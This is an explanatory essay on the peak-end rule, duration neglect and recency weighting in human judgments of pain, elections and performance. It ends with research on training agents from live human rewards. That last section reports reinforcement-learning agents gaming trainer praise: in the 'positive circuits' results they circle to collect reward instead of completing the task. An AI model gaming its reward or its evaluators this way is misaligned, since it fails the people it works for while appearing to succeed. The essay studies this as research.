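Of the 32 students, 22 (69 percent) chose the long trial, although the short one involved less total pain. The students reported their discomfort moment by moment on a scale from 0 to 14. Average discomfort at 60 seconds was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one, and it fell by 2.65 points during the long trial's extra half minute. If 8.4 was the worst moment in both trials, the peak-end rule with α = ½ gives a discomfort score of 8.4 for the short trial and about 7 for the long one, which may explain the students' preference.

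Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by two points or more as the water warmed, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 reported little or no improvement, and six of them chose the short one. The peak-end rule predicts this near-even split because the final moment was about equally bad in both trials for these students, whereas a general liking for long trials would have led most of them to choose the long one.

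The students then compared the trials. Most said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, although it contained all the pain of the short one. Six thought the long trial had been shorter and nine saw no difference, but on average the students judged the relative durations correctly. Their choices correlated at 0.80 with their comparison of overall discomfort and only 0.16 with their comparison of durations. Kahneman and colleagues therefore attribute the neglect of duration to attention, because people had the information and did not use it.

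Someone could give duration a little weight and still choose the long trial because the ending counts for more, so the choice doesn't by itself prove that duration counts for nothing. A recency-weighted sum, for example, could produce the same choice, but only if the weights are very steep. If discomfort was steady at 8.4 for the first minute and then fell in a straight line to 5.7, the long trial comes out better only if a moment's weight halves roughly every 25 seconds or faster.

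In a repetition without the moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial. If participants had chosen at random, a majority at least that large, for either trial, would occur about one time in ten. Across both experiments, 46 of 69 chose the long trial, which is much less likely to happen by chance, but the sample is still small for such a well-known result. The cold-water experiment does not appear to have had a registered replication, in which researchers commit to their methods and analysis before collecting data.

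Kahneman and colleagues call choosing the long trial a mistake. None of the students mentioned an advantage that would justify the extra pain. The researchers also doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds, but they did not test this. They point out a difficulty for doctors, because few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to have a better memory of a procedure, but patients who had experienced both versions would generally choose the longer one. Experience usually makes a choice better informed, but here it leads people to choose more pain. The researchers leave open which preference should count.

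### Colonoscopy patients

Redelmeier and Kahneman studied the same question in hospital patients, whose pain came from medical procedures and varied much more in duration. Their first study covered patients undergoing colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. Patients rated their pain every minute, then judged the whole procedure immediately afterwards and again a month later. The worst moment and the final few minutes predicted these judgments well, but duration did not. The doctor and nurse, who hadn't seen the ratings, showed the same pattern when they judged the patient's discomfort.

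Patients whose colonoscopy ended painfully may differ from others in ways that also affect their memories, so the researchers ran an experiment. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 682 patients to a standard procedure or one with a gentler ending, in which the tip of the instrument rested in the rectum for up to three minutes before removal. Staff opened the envelope with the assignment only at the final stage, so it could not affect how they carried out the earlier stages. Patients did not know which version they had.

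| Average result | Standard ending | Gentler ending |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0 to 10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0 to 10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered total discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The gentler ending improved patients' memories of the procedure only slightly, by half a point, or about a fifth of the standard deviation between patients. The trial also does not show that people prefer more pain to less, because patients who had the modified procedure did not clearly suffer more in total. Average pain multiplied by duration was about 99 for the standard procedure and 97 for the modified one. The cold-water experiment is better evidence on that point because it added pain to an otherwise identical episode.

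The effect on behaviour is less certain. In the main analysis, the two groups' return rates over a median follow-up of 5.3 years were 48 and 53 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. After Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for previous colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and abnormal findings, the odds of returning were 41 percent higher with the gentler ending, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 96 percent. They chose these factors because they predicted return in the same data, so the adjusted result is weaker evidence than a significant difference in the main analysis would have been. Memory seemed to be related to later decisions. Among patients who ranked colonoscopy as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences, 45 percent returned, compared with 64 percent of those who ranked it the least bad.

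The trial can also be used to check how much each part of the procedure mattered. The table below compares its correlations with those from the films. The film figures are averages of correlations calculated within each viewer, while the colonoscopy figures are correlations across patients, so only the order within each column is informative.

| Correlation with the overall judgment | Pleasant films | Unpleasant films | Colonoscopy |
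|---|---|---|---|
| Most intense moment | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| End | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Beginning | not reported | not reported | 0.32 |
| Average of all moments | not reported | not reported | 0.56 |
| Duration | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Average pain predicted patients' memories of a colonoscopy better than either peak or end pain did, and pain in the first three minutes predicted them about as well as pain in the last three. These results are hard to reconcile with the steep recency weighting that could explain the cold-water choices. If a moment's weight halved for every 25 seconds before the end, the start of a 27-minute procedure would have almost no weight. Early pain may have predicted memories partly because patients who hurt early also hurt late. Even so, we can't assume that a recency rate per second that fits one episode will fit another.

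Most of the colonoscopy patients had received sedatives or painkillers, and critics have argued that this makes their ratings a poor guide to ordinary memory. Drugs are probably not the whole reason for duration neglect, since duration also predicted ratings poorly among the patients who had none. The wording of the question doesn't explain it either, because the patients rated "the total discomfort from the procedure". Someone asked how a film was, by contrast, might reasonably describe its typical quality and ignore its length.

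### Peak-end or average?

In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes from research on the peak-end rule. Peak-end scores had a correlation of 0.581 with overall judgments (95 percent interval 0.487 to 0.661), which accounts for about a third of the variation in judgments. The peak-end effect was stronger than the effects of the beginning, the least intense moment, the trend and the variability of the experience. Duration had essentially no effect. But the overall average predicted judgments about as well as the peak-end score.

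These two predictors are hard to separate because they usually rise and fall together. An episode with a terrible worst moment and a bad ending tends to be bad on average too, partly because the average includes both moments. The problem was acute in the film study. For unpleasant films, the peak and the end correlated at 0.91, and once Fredrickson and Kahneman controlled for the peak, the end had almost no predictive power left (0.04). They also calculated the average feeling during each film, which added no information. Their data therefore support duration neglect much better than they support a special role for endings.

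Averaging across people can also hide the difference between plain averaging and peak-end weighting. Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, repeated Varey and Kahneman's task and analysed each participant separately. Of the 37 students who saw the ratings in the original format, 59 percent mainly used a plain average of all the ratings and 19 percent mainly used the peak and end. But the group's mean judgments correlated at 0.87 with the plain average and 0.84 with the peak-end score. Without the peak-end users, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.63.

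The peak-end and average scores correlated at 0.55 across the episodes. If two equally variable scores correlate at 0.55, an even blend of them correlates at √((1 + 0.55)/2) = 0.88 with each. A group in which some people average and others use the peak and end can therefore look as though everyone averages, or as though everyone uses the peak and end. The individual results are not very stable, however. In a second number format, which differed only by adding empty boxes for the unused time, 58 percent of students mainly used the peak and end and 29 percent the plain average. Liersch and McKenzie think the difference between the formats was probably random.

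Reversing a sequence gives a cleaner test. The episodes 2, 5, 8 and 8, 5, 2 have the same average, peak and duration, but with α = ½ the peak-end score is 8 for the first and 5 for the second. Varey and Kahneman's participants were highly sensitive to such trends, which a plain average cannot explain. However, they may have been responding to the improvement itself, in line with the preference for improving sequences that Loewenstein and Prelec found for future events. The colonoscopy trial also counts, though weakly, against a plain average. With the gentler ending, remembered discomfort fell by 0.5, compared with 0.45 for the peak-end score (again with α = ½) and 0.2 for average pain. The 95 percent interval for the fall in remembered discomfort runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, which includes both of the other figures.

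Which rule people follow matters to anyone using their judgments to train an agent. Averaging and summing rank episodes of equal length in the same order, so if evaluators average, modelling their judgments as sums causes errors only when episodes differ in length. If they overweight peaks and endings, it can cause errors even when the lengths are equal.

### Whether endings are special

Stephanie Tully and Tom Meyvis questioned in 2016 whether people give endings extra weight. They reproduced results that fit the end effect, but their further experiments pointed to other causes, and they concluded that people do not overweight a moment simply because it comes last. A New York Magazine excerpt in NYU Stern's *Professor Tom Meyvis' research on memory and the "end effect"* goes further and suggests that the effect "may not be real". The experiments support the narrower conclusion that an ending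 gets no special weight from its position, though it can still change a judgment a great deal.

In a study that Fredrickson completed in 1990, pairs of strangers talked for three half-hour sessions. Some expected to continue on another day, while others believed that the last session was the end of their acquaintance. Feelings during the final conversation corresponded closely to judgments of the whole relationship among those who thought it was over, but not among those who expected to meet again, although the conversation was just as recent for both groups. An evaluator might likewise give extra weight to the last second of a recording if it looks like the end of a task, but not if the recording stops halfway through.

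The meaning of an ending can also cancel the effect of earlier moments on people's overall judgment. Ziv Carmon and Kahneman had people wait in simulated queues. Those who joined an unusually short queue felt good and stayed hopeful for quite a while, even when it moved slowly. Once they gave up hope of a quick exit, their mood turned sharply negative, and their overall judgments reflected only this disappointment. The peak-end rule overstates the influence of the earlier good moments in this case.

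Endings also strongly affect how people judge whole lives from descriptions. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001), participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. They also rated a terrible life as more desirable if it had extra years that were only moderately bad. Like the people who judged Varey and Kahneman's lists, they were not recalling their own experiences, so remembered snapshots of an episode can be only part of the explanation.

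### When duration counts

Carey Morewedge and colleagues found in 2009 that people take duration into account when an experience is familiar, such as a ringing telephone or their usual commute. People know how long their commute normally takes, so they can recognise a long one, but few know how long a colonoscopy should last. Kahneman and colleagues had expected duration to matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than people anticipate.

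The way information is displayed can have a similar effect. Liersch and McKenzie showed some students the discomfort ratings as bar charts with room for ten bars, one for each five minutes of a possible 50. A 15-minute episode filled three spaces and left seven empty. Students who saw the charts judged episodes significantly worse with each increase in duration, from 15 to 25 to 35 minutes. With the two number formats, the average judgment rose only from 45 to 48 out of 100 over the same range. A sum of the ratings best fit the judgments of 37 percent of the students who saw charts, compared with 5 percent of those who saw the original lists.

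A second experiment, with 120 students, showed that the charts had not made people add up the discomfort. When the researchers cut off each chart at the end of the episode, students partly neglected duration again, even when longer episodes had visibly wider charts. The students were apparently estimating how much of the chart the bars filled. In a chart with a fixed width of 50 minutes, that proportion rises with the total discomfort, but in a chart cut to the episode's length, it reflects the average. Making duration visible therefore helped only when the easiest estimate depended on the total.

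Nearly all of this evidence concerns episodes that lasted seconds or minutes, and Fredrickson and Kahneman warned against extending it to days or months. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) tested the rule on everyday well-being by comparing people's repeated reports of how they felt with their later summaries of the same period. The influence of peaks and ends depended on whether the summary question was general or specific, and on whether the researchers defined a peak or an end as a single state, a day or a week. Over longer periods, someone applying the rule must decide how long a "moment" is. The last moment of a month could be its final hour or its final week, and the choice can change the prediction.

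## Judging another agent's record: allocators, politicians and employees

A politician who expects a verdict from voters in four years can plan for it, whereas a patient's judgment of a colonoscopy comes too late to change how it went. If voters give the last year more weight than the first, the politician has a reason to make the last year good, even if that makes the other three worse. In laboratory games and surveys, people do usually give more weight to the recent part of someone else's record. Election results mostly fit this pattern, but in one study that matched votes to tax records, the earliest year counted most.

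### Sixteen payments from an allocator

It is hard to tell from an election whether voters overweight the recent past or have good reasons to rely on it. A new government inherits its predecessor's economy and its policies take time to work, so its last year in office may be better evidence of its ability than its first. Huber, Hill and Lenz (2012), in *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*, designed a game that removes this reason for relying on recent performance. A computer "allocator" paid each participant in tokens for 16 rounds, and the participant then chose whether to keep or replace it. Every round was equally informative about the allocator. The researchers told participants to weight all the payments equally and gave them an incentive to do so, which made adding up the payments the right rule.

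The researchers told 205 participants about the choice at the start and 418 after round 12, when only four payments remained. Those who learned late gave the last four payments more weight, relative to the whole record, than those who had known from the start.

Attention is a more likely cause of this difference than fading memory alone, because the payments were equally old for both groups when they chose. Someone who does not expect to judge an allocator has little reason to track what it pays, and may start counting only in round 13.

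Two further experiments found other influences on the choice. In one, gains or losses from a lottery unrelated to the allocator's performance affected whether participants kept the allocator. In the other, the wording of a question led participants to give recent payments more weight than the overall record, so their time weights depended partly on how the question was asked. In an election, it is often a candidate who asks the question, and the candidate can choose the period that makes the record look best or worst.

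### From coefficients to a recency factor

Huber and colleagues do not express their results as recency factors, but these can be derived from the published coefficients. The regression uses two quantities to predict whether a participant keeps the allocator: A, the average payment over all 16 rounds, and D, the average over the last four rounds minus A. An evaluator who weights every round equally responds only to A, so the coefficient on D should be zero. Among the participants who learned late, the coefficients were 0.076 on A and 0.035 on D.

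These coefficients are not themselves the weights of early and late rounds, because the last four rounds also enter A. An extra token in a late round raises A by 1/16 and the last-four average by 1/4, so it raises D by 3/16. An extra token in an early round raises A by 1/16 and lowers D by 1/16. The effects of one token are therefore

late round: (0.076 + 3 × 0.035)/16 = 0.0113

early round: (0.076 − 0.035)/16 = 0.0026

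A late token counted about 4.4 times as much as an early one. By the same calculation, it counted about 1.4 times as much for participants who knew from the start.

With a recency factor of b per round, the average weight of the last four rounds divided by that of the first twelve is

3(1 − b⁴) / (b⁴(1 − b¹²))

Setting this equal to each ratio gives the recency factors below.

| | Learned after round 12 | Learned at the start |
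|---|---|---|
| Weight of a late token relative to an early one | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Recency factor b, per round | 0.81 | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Half-life, in rounds | 3.3 | 14 to 17 |
| Weight of the first round relative to the last | 4% | about half |

These figures are rough because the underlying estimates are statistically weak and change with the specification of the regression. The ratio also magnifies any error, since its denominator is a small difference between two coefficients. A true coefficient on D of 0.025 would give a ratio of 3.0 and a b of 0.86, while 0.045 would give a ratio of 6.8 and a b of 0.75. The regression also compares only two blocks of rounds, so it cannot distinguish a gradual decline from a sudden step after round 12. A step is the pattern to expect if people began paying attention when they heard about the choice.

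The harm such weights do depends on whether the allocator can react to them. Suppose each payment reflects the allocator's fixed quality plus independent luck. A weighted average of the payments is then as precise as a plain average of (Σw)²/Σw² payments, where w is each round's weight. For the participants who learned late, this is 9.8 of the 16 rounds, a loss of about six rounds of evidence. Those who knew from the start lost less than half a round.

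The allocators in the experiment were computers that did not adapt to the participants. An allocator that could choose when to pay could have withheld four early tokens and paid one extra token near the end. The participant would have received three fewer tokens but been more satisfied, and the allocator would have been slightly more likely to keep its place.

### Why voters rely on the final year

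The results of American presidential elections closely follow the economy in the election year and hardly reflect the three years before it. The election year is a poor guide to the whole term because the timing of booms and recessions is largely luck. If the 2008 financial crisis had come a year later, after the election, John McCain might have beaten Barack Obama. Maclay (2014), in *Study looks for reason, solutions for voters' short-term view of economic returns*, cites research suggesting that voters would have elected a different president in 1952, 1968 and 2000 if they had considered the economy over all four years.

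Voters do not seem to want this. Healy and Lenz (2012), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, found that people intend to judge presidents on cumulative growth over the term. When asked how they evaluate a president's economic record, they said they give all four years roughly equal weight, with only slightly more for recent ones.

Healy and Lenz (2014) showed participants graphs of the economy in each year of an unnamed president's term. One graph covered Jimmy Carter's term and another covered Bill Clinton's first. Carter's economy had higher total growth, but participants consistently rated Clinton's much more highly because it finished better. Forgetting cannot explain this, since participants could see the figures for every year.

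Healy and Lenz explain this as attribute substitution, Kahneman's term for answering an easier question than the one you mean to answer. Voters want to know total growth, but newspapers and government agencies mostly report the latest change in income or unemployment, so voters use recent growth instead without noticing. When the researchers gave people the cumulative growth figures, the emphasis on the election year disappeared.

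This last result is evidence against the view that voters rely on the final year because they consider it the best evidence. The yearly figures were still available alongside the cumulative one, so voters who believed that could have kept using the final year. But the result does not quite prove that people were trying to weight the years equally. They may use whichever number takes the least effort, as the students who judged discomfort from bar charts seemed to do, and the cumulative figure happens to weight every year equally.

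It is also somewhat unclear what equal weighting should mean. Total growth over a four-year term gives each year's growth equal weight. But a percentage point of growth in year one raises income in all four years, while a point in year four raises it only in the last, so total income received over the term gives the four years' growth weights of roughly 4, 3, 2 and 1. If total income is the standard, a voter who counts each year's growth equally gives too much weight to the later years.

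### What Swedish votes followed

*Digging into the Pocketbook* (Healy, Persson and Snowberg, 2017) found the opposite pattern in people's actual votes. It first repeated the graph experiment with 1,958 Swedes, who between them rated 125 invented four-year records. The Swedes answered much as Americans had. The coefficients on growth in years one to four were 0.10, 0.26, 0.34 and 0.51, so a point of growth in the last year improved the rating five times as much as a point in the first. A recency factor of about 0.65 per year fits these coefficients best, which gives a half-life of 1.6 years.

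The researchers then studied the 2010 Swedish election. They matched a national election survey to tax records of each household's disposable income in every year of the government's term, and tested which year's change in income best predicted a vote for the governing centre-right coalition, the Alliance. The coefficient was 0.20 for the first year, 0.11 for each of the next two and 0.059 for the election year. The table shows both sets of coefficients as shares, next to the two standards described above.

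| Share of the total weight | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If total growth is what counts | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| If total income is what counts | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Swedes rating graphs | 8% | 21% | 28% | 42% |
| Swedes voting, by change in own income | 42% | 23% | 23% | 12% |

The Alliance introduced a large tax cut for people in work in its first year, before the global recession hit Sweden. Healy and colleagues explain the voting pattern by arguing that voters credited the government for the cut but did not blame it for a recession that began elsewhere. The cut mainly benefited workers on low and middle incomes, who were not the coalition's traditional supporters, so loyalty among the recipients probably doesn't fully explain the result. After the researchers controlled for how people had voted in 2006, the first year's coefficient was still the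 largest, but its difference from years two and three was no longer statistically significant in the full sample.

The shares are also close to what we would expect if voters responded to their total income over the term. A household that gained in 2007 and kept the gain had more money for the whole term, and may have voted for that reason, without remembering when the gain came. One election is not enough to separate these explanations, because the biggest policy and the longest-lasting income changes both came in the first year.

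The two Swedish results are compatible if the source of information matters. People judge the national economy from reported figures, which emphasise the latest change. They learn about their own income from their bank accounts, where a tax cut from three years ago still affects the amount they receive every month. In that case, the same person can overweight the end of a graph and still give proper weight to the early part of a term when voting.

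### Misinformed voters and memorable booms

Hellwig and Marinova (2016), in *When evaluating a president’s economic performance, voters look across their entire record*, dispute the idea that voters are short-sighted. Before the 2012 US election, they asked one random group how the economy had changed over the past year, and another how it had changed since Obama took office. The two periods had different trends, so the right answers differed. If voters mainly keep track of the recent past, the first group should have answered more accurately.

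| Correct answers | Past year (539 people) | Whole term so far (505 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 47% | 60% |
| Economic growth | 41% | 28% |

Neither group knew much, and people were not generally better informed about the past year. The original paper, *More Misinformed than Myopic* (2014), also reports that the choice of period had no consistent effect on whether people's economic assessments correlated with their votes.

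This is good evidence against the idea that voters have an accurate picture of last year and know nothing about the years before. It is weaker evidence about how much weight they give each year. A voter who wrongly believes that growth collapsed last year can still vote on that basis, and an answer about the whole term may mostly reflect impressions from recent months. The study measured what people knew about each period and whether their answers predicted their votes, whereas the graph experiments varied each year's growth separately and could measure its effect.

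Voters may also give extra weight to the best year of a term, not only the election year. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Economic voting behavior*, applied the peak-end rule to 595 elections in 70 countries between 1960 and 2020. They defined the peak as the highest annual growth rate during the term and the end as growth in the election year. After controlling for overall economic performance, a one-point increase in the average of the two went with a 1.5-point increase in the governing party's vote share. The peak had a stronger effect than the end.

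A government with growth of 3 percent in each of four years has the same average growth as one with 2, 6, 2 and 2 percent. Their peak-end scores are 3 and 4, so the second government would gain about 1.5 points of the vote from its one good year, even though that year is long past by election day and growth in the election year is lower than under the first government. A recency-weighted sum with b between 0.65 and 1 would not put the second government far ahead, and at b = 0.65 would put it behind.

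Shen and colleagues define peak growth as growth in the best year, whereas the peak in the cold-water experiments was the most intense moment. A severe recession therefore does not count as a peak, however well people remember it. They also used world oil prices and US interest rates to isolate changes in growth that the government had not caused. This helps only if these affect votes through growth alone, and voters may well resent expensive petrol for its own sake. The association between booms and votes is therefore better supported than the claim that voters apply a peak-end rule.

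### Whole lives, moral character and performance reviews

People also emphasize endings when they judge individuals, even when they have only a short written description. Mildly pleasant final years can lower the rating of a wonderful life, which *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* calls the James Dean effect, after the actor who died young.

Quite a gentle recency weighting could produce the James Dean effect. Suppose someone lives 30 years that each rate 9 out of 10, and consider adding five years that each rate 6. The sum rises from 270 to 300. With recency weighting, the extra years push the good ones further back, and the longer life scores lower whenever

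9(1 − b³⁰) > 6

which holds for b below about 0.964. A weight that falls by 3.6 percent a year is enough. Averaging has the same effect without any recency at all, because the extra years bring the average down from 9 to about 8.6, so the James Dean effect alone cannot reveal which rule people use.

*Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* proposes that events after a death act much like ordinary endings and change how people rate the life that preceded them. The dead person cannot feel these events, so raters must be responding to something other than the total of that person's good and bad experiences. The paper notes that most earlier work varied how pleasant the ending was, not what it meant. Raters may be judging the life as a story, which is better if, for example, the person's life's work succeeds a year after their death.

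Moral judgments show a similar pattern. George Newman, Kristi Lockhart and Frank Keil found in 2010 that people gave heavy weight to how someone behaved shortly before death, even after a much longer period of opposite behaviour. The effect appeared only when the change was intentional. The researchers attribute it to a belief that a late change in behaviour reveals the person's true self, which would make it better evidence of character than earlier behaviour. That belief may be wrong, but it is a reason for weighting the end rather than a lapse of memory or attention.

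In 2007, Jochen Reb and Russell Cropanzano found that ratings of employees depended on the trend of their performance as well as its average, with improvement earning better ratings than decline. Suppose one salesperson closes 40, 50 and 60 deals in successive quarters and another closes 60, 50 and 40, so that both close 150. A manager choosing whom to promote might sensibly prefer the first, because the latest quarter is probably the best forecast of the next, but that reason doesn't apply to a bonus for work already done. A single rating is often used for both decisions, and a later reader can't tell how much of it is a forecast and how much is a summary of past performance.

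The rounds of the allocator game were equally informative, so forecasting could not justify giving the late ones more weight. Participants still overweighted them when they learned late that they would have to choose. Recency in ordinary performance reviews may be partly sensible, but the game shows that people can favour recent performance even when it has no extra predictive value.

### How politicians respond

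In 1975, the economist William Nordhaus modelled how a government seeking re-election would manage the economy if voters' memory of earlier years fades. In his model, voters dislike both unemployment and inflation. The government can reduce unemployment quickly by stimulating the economy, but inflation builds up later as people come to expect rising prices. It therefore tolerates high unemployment early in its term, which lowers expected inflation, and then lets unemployment fall until election day. Much of the inflation arrives after the vote. This produces a political business cycle, in which the economy follows the electoral calendar.

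The weights from the Swedish graph experiment suggest how strong this incentive could be. Suppose a stimulus adds one point to growth in the election year and takes two points off growth the following year. The gain adds 0.51 to the party's evaluation at the coming election. The loss falls in the first year of the next term, when each point counts for only 0.10, so it subtracts 0.20 at the election after that. A party that cares equally about both elections still benefits overall, and would do so for any loss of up to about five points. Caring about the later election doesn't remove the incentive, because voters will weight the years the same way then.

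With the weights from actual Swedish votes, the result reverses, and the stimulus would gain 0.059 at the first election and lose 0.40 at the second. A government facing such voters should do its most popular work early, and the Alliance did introduce its main tax cut soon after taking office. Its share of the vote rose at the next election, though it lost its majority.

The best-known case supporting the model is that of Richard Nixon, who in 1971 and 1972 pressed Arthur Burns, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, to loosen monetary policy before the presidential election. Nixon won in a landslide, and high inflation followed, though the oil shock of 1973 contributed to it. Maclay reports that Healy and Lenz also cite similar manoeuvres in Russia, Turkey and Mexico. These cases show that some leaders have acted as the model predicts, but not how common such behaviour is, because people remember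 the cases that fit.

Broader tests have been less favourable. In the 1990s, Alberto Alesina, Nouriel Roubini and Gerald Cohen examined industrial democracies and found little sign that growth regularly rose or unemployment fell before elections. They found more evidence of manipulation in policy, such as looser budgets and monetary policy. Adi Brender and Allan Drazen later found that the increase in budget deficits around elections came mainly from new democracies, where voters and journalists had less experience of the tactic.

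The lack of regular booms does not show that governments have no incentive to time them, because a government may try and fail. Growth responds to policy with a delay that nobody can predict precisely, and Nixon needed help from a central banker whom many later presidents could not have pressured in the same way. Public spending and taxes are easier to schedule, which may be why there is better evidence that governments time them around elections. Effort is even easier to schedule. Rohlfs, Sullivan and McNab (2014) note that a president has an incentive to divert energy from other objectives in a re-election year, and this would barely show up in the national accounts.

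Nordhaus's model also depends on voters who look mainly at the period before an election. If the best year of the term matters as much as Shen and colleagues found, a government can benefit from a boom at any time, so it has less reason to save one for the end of the term, though it still has a reason to prefer one spectacular year to four steady ones.

Healy and Lenz propose that statistical agencies publish growth over the whole term alongside the latest figures, so that the number voters are looking for is the easiest to find. This would weaken the incentive to sacrifice growth early in a term for growth later in it. It would do nothing about costs that arrive after the election, because figures published by election day can't include them.

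## Training agents with live human rewards

Between 2009 and 2014, the computer scientists W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published a series of experiments in which people judged an agent while it was acting, by pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it. People who react within a second have little to forget, so uneven memory of the agent's behaviour hardly affects their judgments. How far ahead the agent looks for further rewards matters more. In many of these experiments, agents did worse the further ahead they looked, because people praised them so freely that they could get more reward by collecting praise than by finishing the task.

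### How TAMER credits a key press

Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The evaluator, whom this literature calls the trainer, watches the agent on a screen and gives rewards by pressing keys. From these key presses, the program fits a reward model r̂(s, a), which predicts how strongly the trainer will reward action a in state s. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward and adds nothing for later steps, so its discount factor γ is 0.

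An agent that ignores the future can still learn a difficult task. Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, where a badly placed block can cause trouble many moves later, and by the third game the agents cleared 66 lines on average. When Knox and Stone tried a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games. Other algorithms eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games. Knox and Stone argue that the agent doesn't need to look ahead because the trainer does. A person who sees a block land badly knows what it will lead to and can punish the move at once.

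The presses still arrive slightly late. In mountain car, a standard test problem, a car in a valley must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. It acts about every 0.15 seconds, and people need at least 0.2 seconds to react, so a press always refers to an action that is already over. TAMER divides the press among recent steps according to the probability that each was the one the trainer meant. If f is the probability density of the trainer's delay, the credit for a step is the area under f between the step's end and its start. For mountain car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a press comes just as a step ends, the shares are:

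| When the step took place | Overlap with the window | Share of the press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s before the press | none | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 37.5% |
| Earlier | none | 0% |

These shares are time weights, but the designers took them from research on reaction times rather than from how trainers judge. If a trainer takes three seconds to realise that an action was a mistake and then punishes it, the system lowers the predicted reward of whatever the car did in the 0.6 seconds before the punishment. Knox and Stone left tasks with delayed results for future work.

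### The discount factors of earlier projects

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, collected the discount factors of every earlier project they knew of that had trained agents with live human rewards, writing to the researchers for three that had not appeared in print. Designers of ordinary reinforcement learning rarely set γ below 0.9. These projects mostly used 0.9 or less:

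| Project | γ | Effective horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER (2009) | 0 | 1 |
| Agent in an online social world (2006) | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Simulated kitchen (2008) | 0.75 | 4 |
| Robot study (2011) | 0.75 | 4 |
| Robot trained by voice (2010) | 0.9 | 10 |
| Robot taught by imitation and feedback (2011) | 0.9 | 10 |
| Controller for a prosthesis (2011) | 0.99 | 100 |

The prosthesis controller also had a short effective horizon, despite its γ of 0.99, because its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds. A reward one second (200 steps) ahead counted for 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of an immediate one, and the effective horizon was half a second. With the 0.8-second steps that Knox and Stone used in their later experiments, the same γ gives a horizon of 80 seconds. The prosthesis controller would have needed a γ of about 0.99994 to match that.

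### Positive circuits

People who train agents tend to praise more than they punish. In the simulated kitchen, 16 of 18 trainers gave more rewards than punishments during the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or mountain car, 45 gave more reward than punishment in total, and one gave equal amounts. The 45 included all eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

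This generosity does no harm at γ = 0, where the agent only compares the actions available now. A far-sighted agent adds up the reward it expects, so it may find a loop of actions that gives it net positive reward each time it repeats. Knox and Stone pointed this out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* and called it the positive circuits problem.

Suppose a trainer gives 1 for each step towards a goal, −0.5 for each step away and 5 for reaching it, after which the episode ends. An agent next to the goal can enter and collect 5. It can also step back and forward forever, which earns −0.5, then 1, then −0.5 again, with the return

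(−0.5 + γ) / (1 − γ²)

| γ | Enter the goal | Step back and forth | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −0.5 | Enters |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.4 | Enters |
| 0.9 | 5 | 2.1 | Enters |
| 0.99 | 5 | 24.6 | Circles |
| 1 | 5 | no upper limit | Circles |

The switch comes at γ ≈ 0.954. A larger reward for reaching the goal would move that point closer to 1, but at γ = 1 no finite reward is enough. The trainer in this example praised every right step and punished every wrong one, and the only mistake was making the punishments half as strong as the praise.

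Knox and Stone first looked for the problem in reward models that 19 people had already produced by training TAMER agents on mountain car. They gave each model to an agent that did plan ahead, and varied γ. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, where the car never left the valley within the 400-step limit. At γ = 0.99, 18 did. The agents collected more predicted reward as they got worse at the task. All five of the agents that Knox and Stone watched at γ = 1 were going round in circles. But these trainers had taught an agent with a γ of 0, and they might have given different rewards if they had seen it circling.

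### The grid-world experiment

To let trainers respond to a far-sighted agent, Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER. It learns a reward model from key presses as TAMER does, but chooses actions by value iteration, a standard planning method. The program stores a value V for every state and repeatedly replaces it with

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r̂(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. Each round of updates carries information about later rewards one step further back. At γ = 0, the second term vanishes and VI-TAMER acts like TAMER.

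A simulated robot frog had to find water in a maze of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 moves. The program updated the values of all 30 cells about 40 times between moves, so it nearly always acted on the best plan for the rewards it had learned. Any failure was therefore probably due to the goal of maximising those rewards, not to poor planning. Knox and Stone recruited trainers online, randomly assigned each to one of five values of γ, and ended each session after the frog had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. After they removed unusable sessions, each group had between 7 and 10 trainers.

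Performance fell steadily as γ rose. Although the groups were small, the difference in success between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 was also significant, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not.

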